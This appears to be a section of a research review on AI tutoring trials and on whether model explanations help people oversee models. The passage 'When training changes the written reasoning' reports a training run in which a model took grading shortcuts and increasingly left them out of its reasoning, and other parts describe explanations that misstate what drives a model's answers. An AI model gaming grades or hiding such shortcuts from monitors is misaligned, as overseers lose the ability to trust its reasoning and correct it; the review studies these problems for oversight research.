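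A trial at the University of Maryland had the opposite result. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the AI tutor to all 40,000 students, and that 15 of 30 professors added it to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives a drop of 0.29 across all courses, with less statistical certainty. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not attended college.

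About 74% of students' requests to the Maryland tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% involved practice or preparing for tests. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities, including quizzes and assignment submissions, so some of the lost marks may reflect uncompleted work rather than a lack of knowledge. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using mostly supervised, pen-and-paper exams. In that trial, AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations.

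None of these results isolates the effect of the explanations. The Maryland students may have received excellent explanations but stopped doing the exercises. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs and discussed the material as a class. Even *StudentBench*, which compared 13 AI tutors, varied the lesson plans and practice problems along with the explanations. To find out what the explanations contribute, researchers would have to change only the explanations and then test the students without the tutor.

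## Faithfulness, usefulness and human oversight

Students eventually have to manage without the tutor, but people who oversee a model need to know when to step in as it continues to answer.

### An argument about oversight

The argument below is a reconstruction. It draws on papers that Joshi wrote with others, and none of them puts it in this form.

1. To oversee a model, a person has to predict what it will do or catch its wrong answers.
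2. Models write plausible explanations for wrong answers as well as for right ones.
3. So the plausibility of an explanation doesn't show that it helps an overseer do either.
4. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test people at the overseer's task.

The second premise is too weak as it stands, because low plausibility would still be a useful warning sign if explanations of right answers were usually much more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. He and colleagues tested something close to this with a program that scores, from 0 to 1, how well an explanation fits common sense. Across three models and three sets of questions about images, explanations of right answers scored only 0.011 higher on average than explanations of wrong ones. This supports the premise but doesn't settle it, because the program's score doesn't measure whether an explanation convinces a person.

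### Useful to the reader, misleading about the model

Suppose a volunteer at a dog shelter asks the shelter's model whether the dogs can have raisin bread. The model answers "no" and gives the rationale "Raisins can cause kidney failure in dogs," which is true. The volunteer, who was about to hand out the bread, decides against it, so the rationale is useful by the 2023 definition.

But suppose this model answers no to any question containing the word "bread", and the raisins didn't affect its answer. The shelter's manager reads the same rationale, concludes that the model can recognize that raisins are dangerous, and lets it answer questions about grapes unsupervised. Grapes are just as dangerous, but the model's answer to the next volunteer is that they are fine.

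Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give a real example. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked if it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Yet it answered "no" when asked if it is hard to find pork belly there. Chen and colleagues grant that the explanation offers correct and helpful background, and cite Joshi's 2023 study at that point. They object that the explanation gives people a false picture of GPT-4.

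Faithful explanations can also score badly. Suppose the shelter switches to a second model, which answers "yes" to the question about grapes and writes: "Dogs can eat fruit such as apples and bananas, and grapes are fruit." This is how the model reached its answer. One volunteer, who had correctly thought grapes were dangerous, finds the rationale convincing and changes to "yes", so it is "not useful". Another had assumed grapes were fine, but the rationale reminds them of a warning about raisins. They realize the rule about fruit must be wrong and change to "no", so the same rationale is "useful". The manager benefits in both cases, because the rationale shows that the model will probably approve raisins too.

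A defender of Joshi's approach can reply that the measure must match what the explanation is used for. The 2023 study measured whether people answer questions correctly, which is what the volunteers need. A test for the manager would measure whether people can predict what the model will say about other foods. The first model's rationale would fail that test and the second model's would pass. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which judges explanations by how well they predict a model's behavior, gives a similar example, in which a model explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it would show an auditor where the model will refuse too much or too little.

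The reply works, but it means the 2023 results are not evidence about oversight, good or bad. It also leaves a problem with the manager's test, which is only as good as its questions. If they had all been about kinds of raisin bread, the first model's rationale would have passed too. Overseers often worry most about situations that nobody thought to test, so they have a good reason to want faithfulness. An explanation that reflects what drives the model's answers is more likely to keep helping when the questions change.

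### Judging answers without seeing the picture

He and colleagues studied one part of oversight, catching wrong answers. Participants saw a question about a photo, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the photo. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Half the answers were wrong. In the main experiment, the questions came from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge as well as the photo. The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model that takes images and text.

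Some participants also saw a score for the explanation. He and colleagues devised two:

- *Visual fidelity* is the share of an explanation's visual details that are really in the photo. GPT-4o turns the details into yes/no questions, then looks at the photo and answers them.
- *Contrastiveness* is how well the explanation rules out the other answers. A program hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one. The score is the support for the model's answer divided by the total support for all the options.

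For the photo that the model wrongly placed at noon, the explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. Its visual fidelity was 0.50, and multiplying the two gives about 0.29.

Visual fidelity is faithfulness to the photo, not to the model's reasoning. A model can describe a clock accurately without having used it to choose its answer.

Each row of the table gives the results for 30 people, who made 300 judgements between them. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses.

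| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Fidelity × contrastiveness | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 points and cut over-reliance by 15.4. A random score also cut over-reliance, by 10 points, so people seem to grow warier when they see almost any score. But with the random score they rejected more right answers, and their accuracy hardly changed. With the combined score, they accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence than the drop in over-reliance that the score was informative.

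The comparison group also saw explanations, so these results show what the scores add, not whether the explanations helped. A supplementary experiment gives some evidence on that question. Participants saw the model's answer first, then its explanation, then a score. Averaged over the seven groups that worked on A-OKVQA, about 71% of responses were "unsure" at the first stage and 24% at the second. Among the remaining responses, accuracy was about 59% at the first stage and 60% at the second, where chance would give 50%. The explanations led many people to decide, but their judgements remained about as unreliable as before. This is the most direct support for the reconstructed argument in any of Joshi's joint papers.

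It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed to the scores' success. When He and colleagues showed the same numbers under different names, people's judgements barely changed, which suggests they were following the number. No group saw a score without an explanation. The probability LLaVA gave to its own answer also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on A-OKVQA, so a plain confidence figure might have helped people as much. That probability did much worse on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many academic subjects, where the combined score kept some of its value.

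The scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on VizWiz, which consists of photos and questions from blind and low-vision people. On A-OKVQA, the combined score was 0.301 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, averaged over three models, but on VizWiz the gap was 0.056. This is partly because some valid answers are counted as wrong in VizWiz. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers that had high visual fidelity but were counted as wrong, and found that 12 were valid. For a photo of a city skyline, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto", but the dataset's answer was something like "tall buildings".

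People's accuracy on VizWiz still rose from 59.4% to 64.7% when they saw visual fidelity scores, and their over-reliance fell from 55.3% to 44.7%. The VizWiz test had no random-score group, so general wariness may explain some of that fall. The participants were American graduates recruited online, and He and colleagues say the method still needs extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

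### Predicting what the model will do

Chen and colleagues studied the other part of oversight by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a model's answers to related questions from its explanation of one answer. Language models wrote the related questions, and people inferred from the explanation what the model would say. On StrategyQA, when people could infer an answer, it matched GPT-4's actual answer 81% to 84% of the time and GPT-3.5's about 77% of the time. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the figures don't measure how much the explanations helped.

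More importantly, people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation (0.012) with the accuracy of the predictions. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't account for a figure that low. For these 2023 models, at least, a more convincing explanation was no better a guide to what the model would do next.

Newer tests are more favorable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other AI models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

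(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and all of them wrote explanations that helped.

Mayne and colleagues treat this score as a measure of faithfulness, but one of their own experiments gives reason for caution. They replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, which is some evidence that models know things about themselves that other models don't. But the substitutes still gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors could therefore come from another model, such as a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

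Some explanations misled all five predictors, in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and newer models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the stated principle would have expected it to go straight on again.

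The predictors in that study were AI models, and people may get much less from the same kind of help. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger AI judge and 30 for a weaker one. The 28 human participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The model was GPT-4, and the sample was too small to measure such a slight gain precisely. But an overseer who becomes much more confident and hardly more accurate may be worse off, particularly if they check less as a result. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply an answer about police officers.

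Another reason to be careful with AI predictors is that they can predict well while making little use of the explanations, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The models they studied sorted texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The researchers chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, AI predictors scored above 70% knowing only the task and the names of the categories, so they must have shared many of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions.

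This doesn't invalidate the result of Mayne and colleagues, who subtracted the accuracy that predictors achieved without an explanation. But it does mean that AI predictors have resources and habits that human overseers may lack. There is now good evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behavior, but very little evidence that people can extract it.

### When training changes the written reasoning

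Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to hide anything, but training can give a model such a reason. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one small training run, the training process had access to a model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on that reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

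Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google treats this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often Google's products conceal shortcuts.

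Anyone monitoring this model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Plausibility ratings would not have revealed the mistake, but a test of the overseer's task could have, for instance by checking whether readers of the reasoning spot shortcuts the researchers already know about. A good result at the start of training would have been out of date by the end, so researchers would need to repeat the test after any training that rewards or penalizes what a model writes. That includes training on GEN-U, which rewards the text of a rationale regardless of how the model reached its answer.

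### Testing claims about how a model works

Lee and colleagues look for firmer evidence inside the model. They use a translation system to show how hard it is to make falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims about how it works. The system translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Suppose researchers find a neuron, one of the model's small computing units, that causes it to choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron might be responding to doctors or to men. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit the training data, but they make different predictions about new cases, so a sentence about a male nurse would help to tell them apart.

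The same kind of test would have refuted the explanation from the first model at the dog shelter with a single question about grapes. If the model had answered no because of the raisins, it should also have answered no for grapes.

Lee and colleagues compare four common families of methods for studying a model's internals and conclude that none yet meets all three standards. They argue that explanations that hold across different conditions should help researchers find faithful ones. But their standards don't require that an overseer can use the result. A claim about a neuron could meet all three and still not help the shelter's manager predict which questions the model will get wrong.
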